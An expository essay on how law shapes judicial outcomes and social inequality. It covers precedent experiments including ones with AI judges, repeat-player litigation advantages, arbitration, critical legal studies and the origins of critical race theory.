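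Thirty-two judges is a small sample, and a larger version of the experiment produced much weaker results. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, tested 299 judges in seven countries, including most of the original Americans. Sympathy made a difference of nine percentage points. If sympathy had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Outside the United States, some judges received a much stronger precedent, a disguised decision on the same facts, but they upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent supported the opposite outcome.

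The main exception was China, where judges may not cite ordinary earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) found that 60% of judges given the strong precedent reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the other two. Only 29% of the Chinese judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, whereas the American judges cited precedents that seemed not to affect their decisions.

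The experiments do not show that precedent never matters. Spamann and colleagues point out that American courts have all followed the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. Real judges know that a higher court may reverse them and that the public may read their opinions. Judges in the experiments faced neither possibility, so the results may show how much law influences judges when nobody is checking, more than how much it influences them in real cases.

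### AI in the judge's place

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the American version of the war crimes case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. (Eric Posner is the son of Richard Posner, discussed earlier.) Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the human judges, but none worked. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) had already reported the same pattern among 91 students at elite American law schools.

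Posner and Saran's "Silicon Formalism" (2026) repeats a different experiment with a newer model, GPT-5. The original, Klerman and Spamann's "Law Matters—Less Than We Thought" (2024), asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law applied in a lawsuit over a car accident. The accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the people involved lived in the other state. The choice of law could determine whether damages were capped.

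Half the judges were told to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a clear rule, and the others in South Dakota, which has a vaguer standard:

| Court | Which law applies | Judges who followed this | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | That of the state where the accident happened | About 77% | 100% |
| South Dakota | That of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, here probably where the people lived | Under 50% | 100% |

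The experiment also varied which side was more sympathetic, but this had no detectable effect on the judges, which is a reason not to generalise from the war crimes case. However, the judges often awarded full compensation when the law seemed to limit it.

GPT-5's perfect score needs some qualification. Posner and Saran count any departure from the expected answer as an error, but they acknowledge that South Dakota's standard gives judges some discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been lawful. The original study was also public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model may have learned about it in training. The score covers only one legal problem, and on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a broad set of legal reasoning tasks, the best models scored about 88% in October 2026.

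The models may be formalist because they learn law largely from what judges write. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI learns the "official story" of law without the motives behind it. The judges in the war crimes experiment, for example, gave no reasons suggesting that they cared whether the general was sorry, so a model trained on their reasons would not learn of that motive.

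The models may be better than judges at obeying the law. People who go to court are entitled to a decision that doesn't depend on whether the judge likes them, and GPT-4o came closer to providing one. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They add that we would not normally prefer students to experienced judges, so a model that decides like a student is probably a worse judge. But experience may also make judges too confident in their hunches.

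The war crimes case is an unconvincing example of judges softening a bad rule. If it is unjust to convict a general who did not specifically direct his help at war crimes, it is unjust to convict either Vuković or Horvat. Remorse might justify a shorter sentence, but it can't change what "aiding and abetting" means.

The accident case is a better example, since a limit on damages may leave a badly injured person without enough money to live on. Insurers often lobby for such limits, so a judge who avoids one may be protecting the victim from a law that an industry obtained. But voters who wanted cheaper insurance may also have supported the limit, in which case she is overruling them. A model that always applies the limit will do what the insurers wanted in the first case and what the voters wanted in the second.

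## Do courts favour those who use them often?

Even a judge who always follows the law can decide only the cases that people bring to her. The law professor Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that this gives some parties a lasting advantage, whether or not judges are biased. He divided the users of courts into *repeat players*, who litigate similar cases often, and *one-shotters*, who do so rarely. Insurers, prosecutors and tax authorities are repeat players, while a divorcing husband or a woman suing over a car crash is usually a one-shotter. Most repeat players are richer than their opponents. An exception is a homeless alcoholic whom the police bring to court every month, but who has too little money to benefit from the experience.

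Repeat players know what kinds of dispute to expect, so they can write the contract and keep records with a lawsuit in mind. They have specialists ready, and one more case costs them little. They also get to know the people who run the courts. Galanter cites a study of a court that creditors used to collect debts from people's wages. The clerk grouped the large creditors' cases together to save them trips, and he seemed more willing to believe a creditor he knew than a debtor he had never met.

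A repeat player also bargains from a stronger position. If an insurer says its offer is final, a claimant has reason to believe it, because giving way once would weaken the insurer's position in later cases. The insurer can also take risks that a claimant can't. Suppose an injured woman has an even chance of winning $200,000. She might sensibly take $80,000 now, since losing would ruin her. The insurer cares only about the average over many claims, so settling with her saves it $20,000 on average. One-shotters have at least one advantage, since they can fight as hard as they like without worrying about future dealings with their opponent.

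Finally, repeat players have more reason than one-time litigants to care about the rules. They can lobby for favourable ones, and Galanter used Olson's argument about small groups to explain why they should find it easier to organise. They can also win favourable rules in court.

### Playing for rules

Suppose no court has decided whether a warning light counts as a guard on a metal press. An insurer faces 1,000 claims from workers whose presses had only a light. Each worker will get $20,000 if she wins. Nobody knows what the courts will decide, so an ordinary claim is worth about $10,000.

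In 100 of these cases the facts are bad for the insurer, perhaps because the bulb had failed. These claims are worth about $16,000 each, but the insurer pays the full $20,000 to keep them out of court. In ten other cases the worker saw the light flashing and reached into the press anyway. The insurer refuses to settle these and spends $50,000 on lawyers for each. It wins most of them, and the judges write that a warning light can be an adequate guard. The remaining 890 workers now have perhaps one chance in five of winning, so they settle for $4,000 instead of $10,000.

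The strategy costs the insurer about $900,000 and saves it $5.3 million. Every judge was impartial and may have decided her own case correctly, but no court heard about the failed bulbs. The 100 workers with strong claims could have set a better precedent for everyone else, but they had no reason to try because they could not have won more than the insurer offered them.

Galanter takes an example from Stewart Macaulay's research on American car manufacturers in the 1960s. Dealers who had lost their franchises were suing under a statute that required manufacturers to act in good faith. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted rulings that would guide its staff. It settled with dealers who had strong cases and fought those who had weak ones, so the precedents favoured manufacturers.

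Catherine Albiston's *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999) describes the same problem from the worker's side. She analysed court opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives American workers a right to time off for illness or a new child. Workers who use the law successfully often get what they want without a court ruling, so their experiences are missing from the opinions that define everyone's rights. Albiston calls this "losing by winning". Early opinions may also influence later judges.

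Galanter did not think repeat players control the development of law. Judges also respond to legal tradition and to new ideas, and only a small share of lawsuits involve a dispute about what the rule is or should be. The insurer's plan could also fail if workers' lawyers compared notes, since they would learn how much it was paying to avoid a ruling. But a favourable precedent may not help one-shotters much if they never hear of it or can't afford to enforce it.

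### Who wins on appeal?

The best-known test of Galanter's theory, *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987), used a random sample of 5,904 decisions by sixteen American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. The researchers rarely knew how rich the parties were, so they assumed, for example, that a company was stronger than an individual and a state government stronger than a company.

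Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, compared with 36.8% when weaker parties appealed against stronger ones, an advantage of only about five percentage points. The advantage was nine points in disputes where it was clearer who was stronger, such as those between landlords and tenants or employers and employees, but less than two points for companies against individuals.

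The gaps are larger in the federal appeals courts. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), Songer, Sheehan and Haire examined a sample of published decisions from 1925 to 1988. They calculated each group's *net advantage*, which is the percentage of its own appeals that it won minus the percentage of appeals against it that its opponents won. This corrects for courts rejecting most appeals, whoever brings them.

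| Party | Won own appeals | Opponents won theirs | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26.1% | 38.7% | −12.6 |
| Businesses | 30.8% | 33.6% | −2.8 |
| State and local governments | 45.0% | 29.4% | +15.6 |
| Federal government | 51.3% | 25.7% | +25.6 |

Many of the individuals were convicted criminals with hopeless appeals, but this does not explain the whole pattern. In civil cases alone, the federal government had a 26.7-point advantage over individuals. The stronger side's advantage also remained after Songer and colleagues controlled for the judges' political parties.

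Governments gain much more than companies do in both studies, which complicates the claim that courts serve private interests. Businesses had an advantage of only 6.3 points over individuals in the federal courts, and in the 1960s individuals did better than businesses. When a government agency beats a taxpayer or a factory owner, it may be enforcing what voters wanted. Wheeler and colleagues point out that rules of administrative law protect the authority of elected governments, and these rules may also explain some of the agency's success.

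The pattern does not hold everywhere. In the Philippine Supreme Court between 1961 and 1986, individuals had a net advantage of 13.7 points and governments a net disadvantage of 10.8. Haynie (1994), in *Resource Inequalities and Litigation Outcomes in the Philippine Supreme Court*, suggested that courts in developing countries may support redistribution to strengthen their own legitimacy in the public's eyes. Poor people also did better than state governments in the US Supreme Court from 1953 to 1988, where results depended more on the justices' ideology. That ideology may now favour the rich. The business news site Quartz reports research by Yale and Columbia economists showing that Republican-appointed justices side with wealthier parties far more often than they did in the 1950s.

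Better lawyers seem to be one reason repeat players win. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer and Songer combined statistics with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges and found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who help them win. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* found that stronger parties in Israel's High Court of Justice had a limited advantage overall and none against weaker parties who had a lawyer. If that is true more widely, legal aid could remove much of the stronger parties' advantage in decided cases, though it would not stop repeat players from litigating to shape future rules.

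### Why win rates prove so little

All these studies count wins in cases that a court decided. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed why such counts can mislead. Suppose a worker claims a sum *J*. She thinks her chance of winning is *p*, and her employer thinks it is *q*. A trial would cost her *c* and the employer *d*. She should accept any offer above *pJ* − *c*, and the employer should be willing to pay up to *qJ* + *d*. They can therefore agree on a settlement unless

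(*p* − *q*)*J* > *c* + *d*.

If a worker sues her employer for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000, they will go to trial only if she rates her chances more than 30 percentage points higher than the employer does. Competent lawyers seldom disagree that much about a case that is clearly strong or weak. Most trials will therefore involve close cases, and each side should win about half of them.

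This remains true if the judges are biased. Suppose every claim has a score from 0 to 100 for its legal merit, and impartial judges find for workers whose claims score above 50. Claims between 45 and 55 go to trial, and workers win half. Then judges who favour employers take over and require a score of 70. Lawyers soon notice, so the claims that go to trial are those between 65 and 75, and workers still win half. The bias shows up in the settlements. A worker whose claim scores 60 could once have expected a good offer, but now she will get almost nothing.

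A win rate far from 50% does not prove bias either. A bad precedent would have cost the insurer with 1,000 claims much more than a single claim, so it went to court only when it was confident of winning, and it won most of its trials even though the judges were impartial. Priest and Klein recognised that unequal stakes would have this effect. Win rates on appeal can also differ from 50% because losers may appeal to gain time, or because the state pays for their lawyers. In Songer and colleagues' sample, the appeals courts upheld 72% of the decisions they reviewed.

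Calculating net advantage does not solve this problem, because it leaves out disputes that never reached the court. The five-point gap in the state supreme courts could understate the advantage of stronger parties, if they gain most of it in settlements. The gap could also reflect differences in which cases the two sides chose to appeal. To find out, researchers would need to compare settlements in disputes of similar merit, but most settlements are private.

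### Arbitration

A repeat player that writes the contract can also avoid the courts by requiring customers and workers to take disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case. *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500* (Horton, 2025) collected 582 arbitration clauses from the 500 largest American companies. Nearly 80% of the companies imposed arbitration on at least some of their customers or workers, and 77% of the clauses prohibited class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together.

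Horton describes a driver, Sheri Shelton, who sued Walmart on behalf of herself and 14,506 others. She alleged that the company owed them $17.8 million, or about $1,230 each, for overtime, missed breaks and expenses. She had accepted an arbitration clause before starting work, so the court sent her claim to arbitration, presumably on its own. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $1,230. In a similar dispute at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, employees claimed between $2,000 and $29,000 each, but proving a claim would have cost about $200,000.

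Repeat players tend to do well in arbitration. Colvin and Gough (2015) examined 2,802 employment awards and found that employers with more cases won more often and paid less when they lost. They won even more often when they had used the same arbitrator before. One worrying explanation is that arbitrators want companies to choose them again. However, *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*, a post on the arbitration blog Disputing, summarises research by Horton and Andrea Chandrasekher that found no such effect from using the same arbitrator, although employees did worse against the employers that arbitrated most often. Christopher Drahozal, in a *Statement for the Record* to a US Senate committee, argued that businesses win at least as often in comparable court cases. If so, their success in arbitration is not evidence that arbitrators are biased, but it could still reflect the advantages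 Galanter described.

*Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019), the largest of these studies, analysed 40,775 cases from four arbitration providers and found that experience helps both sides. Companies that frequently arbitrated had an advantage, but so did law firms that frequently represented claimants. In several settings, no factor affected a claimant's chances more than whether her lawyers had arbitration experience.

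Some of these lawyers have used mass arbitration to turn the clauses against the companies that wrote them. They file thousands of individual claims at once, and the company has to pay fees on each. Amazon dropped its customer arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 claims left it facing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Other companies have added terms to make mass arbitration harder.

### Repeat players on the other side

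One-shotters can thus gain some of the advantages of repeat players. A *contingency-fee* lawyer, who takes a share of the winnings instead of charging by the hour, may handle hundreds of injury claims and can spread her risks across them, as an insurer does. A union can litigate for its members year after year. In the decades before *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group, deliberately played for rules by first challenging segregation in law schools and graduate schools, where it was easiest to show that black students did not have equal facilities.

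This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks only the rich can shape precedent. But organisations like these are harder to form when the people concerned don't know one another, for the reasons Olson gave. A contingency-fee lawyer also has to let her client decide whether to settle. If the insurer offers the worker with the failed bulb her full $20,000, the lawyer can't turn it down to get a better precedent for her other clients. Class actions partly solve this problem because they combine the claims, which helps explain why companies try to prevent them.

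In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest gave a more optimistic account of how precedent develops. They argued that inefficient rules, which waste more than they save, give people more reason to go to court. Suppose people challenge an inefficient rule every year and an efficient one every five years, and judges decide each challenge by tossing a coin. The inefficient rule will last two years on average and the efficient one ten, so the efficient rule will be in force five sixths of the time, even though no judge is trying to improve the law.

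Rubin's version of the argument works best when both sides expect similar disputes in future. He accepted that if only one side does, as with the insurer and the injured workers, precedent will tend to move in its favour whether or not the result is efficient. The richer side may also have a better chance of winning because it can give the court more information, as in the model in *Litigant Resources and the Evolution of Legal Precedent* (2009). Even an efficient rule may leave one group worse off, because efficiency concerns the total gain and not who receives it.

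AI could narrow the gap in expertise. The best models now do well on tests of legal reasoning, and a tenant can get an explanation of her defences to an eviction at little or no cost. But people without lawyers are the least able to spot a model's mistakes. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving citations or other material invented by AI. It grew to hundreds of entries in 2025, many from people representing themselves. Landlords and debt collectors can use the same models to file more claims, and they have records of earlier cases to guide them. AI will probably most help people who would otherwise not respond to a lawsuit. It is less likely to affect playing for rules, since a well-advised tenant still has no reason to refuse a generous settlement offer for the sake of other tenants.

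## Does law make inequality look legitimate, and do rights help?

One-shotters who lose under rules that repeat players helped to shape usually keep obeying the law, and many presumably think it roughly fair. Critical legal studies (CLS), a movement of left-wing law professors, tried to explain why. Most of its founders had studied law in the 1960s and early 1970s and taken part in civil rights campaigns and protests against the Vietnam War, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Critical Legal Studies Movement*. The Systemic Justice Project's *Ep 2* (2022) traces the network to Yale Law School, where David Trubek was a junior teacher and Duncan Kennedy and Mark Tushnet were students. The first conference met in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1977.

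CLS began where the realists had stopped. Hale and others had argued that the state stands behind every private bargain, but most realists then wanted better-informed judges or expert officials to adjust the results. Moyn (2024), in *Reconstructing Critical Legal Studies*, describes the founders of CLS as wondering why people who had shown that class hierarchy was not natural had only tinkered with it. The new movement made three claims:

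- the indeterminacy thesis: accepted legal materials can justify opposed outcomes;
- the legitimation thesis: law persuades people, including those who lose by it, that the social order is fair or inevitable;
- the critique of rights: claiming legal rights tends to disappoint the people who rely on them.

The claim that law makes inequality look legitimate is independent of the claim that law leaves judges free to choose the outcome. A perfectly clear statute might convince people that the poor deserve their poverty, and judges might have a free choice in every case without convincing anyone of this.

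### Opposed arguments from the same law

In "Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication" (1976), Kennedy argued that contract law contains two conflicting ideals. Individualism lets people pursue their own interests as long as they follow the rules, while altruism requires them to make some sacrifices for each other.

Suppose a manufacturer agrees to supply a metal press for $14,000. Steel prices then double, and the manufacturer asks for $18,000. The customer agrees because she can't wait for another supplier, but later refuses to pay the extra $4,000. A judge can tell her that adults must keep their promises, or tell the manufacturer that it may not exploit her weak position. Each side can also appeal to the other's ideal. The manufacturer may argue that business partners should share unexpected losses, and the customer may argue that the manufacturer took the risk when it named its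 price. The realists had hoped that good policy would settle such cases, but here the policies conflict too.

Roberto Unger made a similar argument in *The Critical Legal Studies Movement* (1983). Contract law lets people choose their own terms, but courts sometimes refuse to enforce very unfair bargains. Lawyers usually treat these refusals as exceptions, but Unger thought a lawyer could build on them to develop a quite different law of contract. He did not expect judges to go that far.

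Lawrence Solum replied to the strongest form of the indeterminacy thesis in 1987. The law is determinate in a case if the legal materials allow exactly one outcome, and indeterminate if they allow every imaginable outcome. If they allow several outcomes but not all, the law is only *underdeterminate*. In the press case, a court may award the manufacturer the extra $4,000 or nothing, but not the customer's house.

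Solum is right that gaps and conflicts in the law do not show that it permits every outcome. But if the law permits both of the outcomes that the parties are fighting over, it does little for the loser that other outcomes are ruled out. The critics need only the weaker thesis that the law often leaves the disputed outcome open, and Moyn reports that few of them ever held the stronger thesis that it permits any outcome at all. Kennedy himself thought that judges' habits of thought constrain them.

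The weaker thesis doesn't explain why, if the law so often allows either result, the results regularly favour the same people. Wythe Holt called this pattern "tilt". The advantages of repeat players might explain some of it. It may also arise because judges, and the losers themselves, share assumptions about which results are reasonable.

### Hegemony and the gallows

The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used *hegemony* to mean the spread through a society of values and beliefs that support the established order. Robert Gordon applied the idea to law. In his view, legal categories such as "owner" and "employee" make one way of organising society seem like the only possible one. People can see society this way without approving of it, as when a worker thinks her wages are unfair but believes that nothing can be done about them.

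The best-known historical case for the thesis comes from England. Between 1688 and 1820 the number of capital statutes rose from about 50 to more than 200, almost all of them concerning property, but executions did not rise with them. The historian Douglas Hay tried to explain this in "Property, Authority and the Criminal Law" (1975), which the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity* reprints with a reply by John Langbein. Reformers argued that milder but more certain punishments would protect property better, yet Parliament repealed none of the capital statutes until 1808.

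Hay answered that the system protected the gentry's authority better than their property. Judges in scarlet robes delivered what amounted to sermons before passing sentence. Courts threw out strong prosecutions over trivial errors, such as calling the accused a "farmer" instead of a "yeoman", which suggested that the law bound everyone. In 1760 the authorities hanged a peer, Lord Ferrers, for killing his steward. About half of the people condemned to death escaped the gallows, and a labourer's best hope was often that a gentleman would ask for a pardon. The gentry could therefore terrify a thief and then earn his gratitude. Hay thought all this helped create a "spirit of consent and submission".

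Langbein tested this against 177 cases from four sessions of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1754 and 1756. The victims who prosecuted were mostly people such as small shopkeepers, craftsmen and innkeepers. Juries acquitted 84 of the 203 accused and often spared a thief's life by undervaluing what he had stolen. Langbein also cited Peter King's count of the reasons for mercy in pardon papers from 1784 to 1787. Good character or previous conduct appeared 126 times, and respectable connections only 13. One judge refused to support a pardon for a highway robber even though the Speaker of the House of Commons had asked for it.

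He also accused Hay of a "legitimation trick". Hay could interpret hanging a lord as an attempt to make the system look fair and letting him go as class rule, so no evidence could count against his theory.

Langbein seems to have shown that gentlemen did not run the criminal courts from day to day. This weakens Hay's argument less than it might appear to, because Hay had accepted that thieves probably robbed more poor people than rich ones, and he thought the law won support partly by protecting the poor. If so, some of that support may have been deserved. E. P. Thompson, who worked with Hay, thought the law's restraints on the powerful were real.

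The charge that the theory is untestable is harder to answer. Hay needed evidence of what labourers believed, but he admitted it was difficult to know how much weight they gave the gentry's arguments. He also noted that riots were common. Letters begging for mercy prove little about belief, since a man facing the gallows had reason to sound grateful whatever he thought.

### Courts and American industry

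*Judicial Deradicalization of the Wagner Act* (Klare, 1978) applied the idea of hegemony to a law that most employers had bitterly opposed. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most American workers in private industry the right to form unions, and required employers to bargain with them. Klare thought it perhaps the most radical statute Congress had ever passed. He argued that it became law in practice only when strikes forced employers to obey it. General Motors and United States Steel signed agreements with unions before the Supreme Court upheld the Act in April 1937.

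Klare argued that the Court then kept the Act's aims of industrial peace, collective bargaining, a limited free choice for workers and some shift in bargaining power, but dropped redistribution, equal bargaining power and democracy at work. In *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel*, which upheld the Act, the Court stressed that the Act "does not compel any agreement whatever", so an employer had to negotiate but could refuse the union's terms. In 1938 the Court added that employers could permanently replace strikers, and in 1939 it refused to protect workers whose employer had fired them for occupying a factory.

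Klare argued that these decisions taught union leaders to see the workplace as a matter of private contract, which made more radical demands seem illegitimate. Many of the decisions looked like victories for labour at the time, and Klare rejected the idea of a plot against unions. He also did not claim that the decisions directly caused unions to become more moderate.

One objection is that Congress may never have wanted the aims that the Court supposedly dropped. David Walsh, who chaired the Senate's labour committee, said in 1935 that the bill would bring workers' representatives to the employer's door but would not look into what happened behind it. Another objection is that Congress itself restricted unions in 1947, which makes the Court's influence hard to isolate. In 1984 the law professor Matthew Finkin attacked Klare's scholarship in what Magner's *Critical Labor Law Theory* calls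 a "scathing broadside". Klare replied that Finkin had criticised the opposite of what Klare had argued. Finkin then denied believing that labour law could have developed in only one way.

Klare's article is good evidence that the Court chose among several readings of the Act. It is weaker evidence about what union leaders believed, because it relies mainly on judicial opinions.

Morton Horwitz argued in *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977) that judges deliberately changed private law to promote economic development, for example by making it harder for people to recover damages when mills and railways harmed them. Farmers and workers therefore bore costs that the businesses would otherwise have paid. If he is right, judges gave industry a large subsidy that nobody had voted on.

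One of Horwitz's examples was *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Rail Road* (1842). Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver, lost a hand because another employee had left a switch in the wrong position. The Massachusetts court held that he could not sue the railway, reasoning that his wages already included payment for such risks. It in effect treated him as having consented to them. According to Horwitz, judges later adopted a more formalist style, which disguised how recent and political such rules were.

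The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson replied in 1979 that Horwitz had misdescribed the older law of contract, and that some of the supposed changes had therefore not happened. In 1981 Gary Schwartz examined nineteenth-century accident cases in New Hampshire and California and found that courts were quite demanding of railways and other businesses. Within CLS, Kennedy objected that law had some influence of its own, separate from economic interests. Moyn admires Horwitz's account but calls it crude for much the same reason.

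Calling a rule a subsidy also requires a baseline. A rule subsidises railways only if they would have paid more under the earlier law, or should have paid more, and historians disagree about both. Even if Horwitz is right about the subsidy, a formalist opinion could reassure an injured worker only if he learned what was in it.

### Do people believe it?

In 1983 the law professor Alan Hyde complained that writers on legitimation assumed people believed in the law and seldom measured whether they did. People may obey from habit, self-interest or fear of punishment. Scholars who infer belief from obedience can't use that belief to explain the obedience. Munger and Seron, in *Legal Studies v. Legal Theory*, similarly asked why critical scholars found it so hard to get beyond "mapping" legal doctrine, and looked for part of the answer in the hierarchy of the law schools where those scholars worked.

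The psychologist Tom Tyler measured people's beliefs about the law for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws (against speeding, littering and shoplifting, for example), how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey. Feeling obliged to obey predicted obedience better than expecting to be caught did, though personal morality predicted it better still. People's views of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got what they wanted.

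These results answer part of Hyde's complaint, because many people do report a duty to obey. They also fit Hay's theory fairly well. If fair procedures make people accept bad outcomes, a government can win support with polite officials and careful trials without changing an unfair distribution of property. Robert MacCoun made this point in 2005, when he called procedural fairness a double-edged sword.

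Other parts of the survey count against the thesis. People who don't shoplift because they think stealing is wrong may not need the law to persuade them. Respondents who had experienced unfair treatment thought less of the authorities, so they did not accept authority uncritically. A person can also believe that she should obey the speed limit without thinking that the rich deserve their money.

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that research had not established that fair treatment makes people obey the law. Law-abiding people may simply be more inclined to trust the police.

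Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck tested more directly whether a legal decision changes people's minds, using the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought other Americans had become more supportive, but their own attitudes did not change. If this is typical, law may be better at making an arrangement seem generally accepted than at making it seem right. That would support the "inevitable" version of the legitimation thesis more than the "fair" version. But the ruling favoured a minority, and we can't safely generalise from it to wages or property.

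### Tushnet and Williams on rights

People can use rights against the powerful, but Tushnet argued in "An Essay on Rights" (1984) that rights are no exception to the claim that law makes hierarchy look natural. He made four objections to rights, which free speech can illustrate.

First, rights are *unstable*, because a small change in circumstances can make them worthless. A right to hand out leaflets is worth less once everyone shops in private malls instead of on public streets. Second, they are *indeterminate*. In a mall, the leafleter's right to speak conflicts with the owner's right to exclude her, and calling both of them rights doesn't settle which one prevails. In 1968 the Supreme Court let union members picket in a private shopping centre on free speech grounds, but by 1976 it had decided that they had no such right.

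Third, talk of rights turns experiences into *abstractions*. People who march together against a war may feel anger, friendship and hope, and Tushnet thought that describing them merely as exercising a right to free speech loses this. Finally, he thought rights *politically unhelpful* to the left. American constitutional rights mostly protect people from the government and do not provide food or housing. Opponents can claim rights too, as the employer in *Lochner* did when he relied on freedom of contract. A movement may also spend years on a lawsuit that it could have spent on organising.

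Patricia Williams, a black law professor, replied in a 1987 article and in *The Alchemy of Race and Rights* (1991). She described how she and a white colleague, Peter Gabel, a founder of CLS, had looked for apartments in New York. Gabel gave strangers a $900 cash deposit without a lease or even a receipt, because he felt that formalities would get in the way of trust. Williams rented from friends but insisted on a detailed written lease. She wanted to show that she was reliable, and she knew that people often assumed black tenants were not.

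Williams saw legal formality as a form of recognition, where Gabel saw distance from other people. Her great-great-grandmother had been a slave, legally someone else's property. Williams argued that black people had described their needs for generations with little response, whereas a claim of right asserts that others owe them something. She agreed with much of what the critics said about the weaknesses of rights, but thought people who had always had rights were too ready to give them up.

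Her reply is strongest against Tushnet's third objection. For someone others have treated as a thing, becoming an abstract holder of rights may be a considerable improvement. But having rights doesn't make them more determinate, and a lease doesn't help a tenant who can't pay the rent.

The fourth objection depends on what happens to movements that use rights. In *Rights at Work* (1994), Michael McCann studied campaigns to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women. The courts largely rejected the campaigners' legal theory, but McCann found that the lawsuits helped recruit workers and put pressure on employers, some of whom agreed to raises. Rights claims evidently don't always distract people from organising. But these workers often had union support, and an isolated worker with the same claim might have gained nothing.

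### The revival

CLS had faded as an organisation by the 1990s. According to a review of Moyn's essay in the online journal Jotwell, CLS had important successes, especially in teaching. Moyn goes further and says American law schools now effectively teach the CLS view of interpretation.

Moyn also wants to revive its larger theory, so he distinguishes two kinds of flexibility in law. *Interpretive underdeterminacy* means that judges can read the same law in different ways. *Functional underdeterminacy* means that different laws can serve the same social purpose. A wage economy needs some employment law, for instance, but that law might allow employers to replace strikers permanently or forbid it. Moyn argues that law can therefore serve domination fairly reliably while leaving room for change. He criticises Horwitz for portraying law as too rigid, and Gordon for making its history look too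 much like a series of accidents.

Moyn writes mainly for the law and political economy movement, which studies how law creates and protects economic power. The New Journal's *Left-Wing at Yale Law* (2021) begins its account of the movement with the shock of the 2016 presidential election. The movement's 2020 manifesto attacked the idea that the economy exists apart from politics and law. Moyn welcomes that criticism but finds little in the manifesto about why law so often favours the powerful, or how it does so when judges could decide otherwise.

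Some of Moyn's opponents on the left would rather leave CLS behind. Talha Syed, writing from within law and political economy, calls it "deeply liberal" and considers the whole argument about indeterminacy a distraction. Marxist critics complain that CLS neglected class and capital. Moyn answers that the two sides are closer than they think, because recent Marxist theories of law also leave room for interpretation and for more than one outcome.

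This middle position is more plausible than either extreme, but it risks the fault that Posner found in economic theories of regulation. If law usually serves the powerful but sometimes does not, almost any decision fits the theory. Moyn's theory would need to predict when the exceptions happen. He concedes that CLS never produced the theory of ideology it called for, and that nobody has since.

The disagreement matters to people who want to reform American labour law. Some of them think a new law should build on the structures of the New Deal, a view that White (2026) attributes partly to their progressive politics. White accepts that the New Deal reforms accompanied an impressive revival of the unions. But if Klare is right that strikes made employers obey the Wagner Act, a stronger statute may achieve little unless workers are organised enough to enforce it.

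## How can law that does not mention race sustain racial hierarchy?

Patricia Williams was one of several scholars who thought CLS paid too little attention to race. Their work became known as critical race theory (CRT), the study of how law creates and maintains racial hierarchy. When CRT began in the late 1970s, American law no longer openly segregated black people or barred them from voting, but they were still much poorer than white people and more likely to be in prison. CRT scholars wanted to know whether law was still part of the reason.

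A *facially neutral* law draws no distinction by race, sex or class in its text. Such a law can exclude people by race as effectively as open discrimination. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, so southern states instead used poll taxes, literacy tests and "good character" exams, and gave officials wide discretion in applying them. Louisiana had 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, according to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

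Hardly anyone now doubts what those rules were for. A neutral law is harder to judge when its makers had some other purpose, or when nobody can prove what their purpose was.

### Whose interests did *Brown* serve?

Black families had challenged segregated schools in court for a century before *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), and at best judges had ordered states to make the separate schools equal. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, Derrick Bell (1980) asked why the Supreme Court changed its position when it did. His *interest-convergence* thesis holds that black people's interest in equality prevails only when it converges with the interests of whites. He added that courts will not order an effective remedy if it threatens the social position of middle- and upper-class whites.

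Bell thought *Brown* had helped white policymakers compete with communist countries for the support of emerging nations. It also reassured black veterans who had come back from the war to discrimination and violence. Some whites also believed the South could not fully industrialise while it was fighting to keep segregation. Poorer whites felt betrayed, because they had relied on segregation to keep them above black people. Bell accepted that some whites opposed segregation on principle, but thought there were too few to end it. He believed black and white interests had diverged again by 1974, when the Court limited judges' power to combine mostly black city school districts with white suburban ones.

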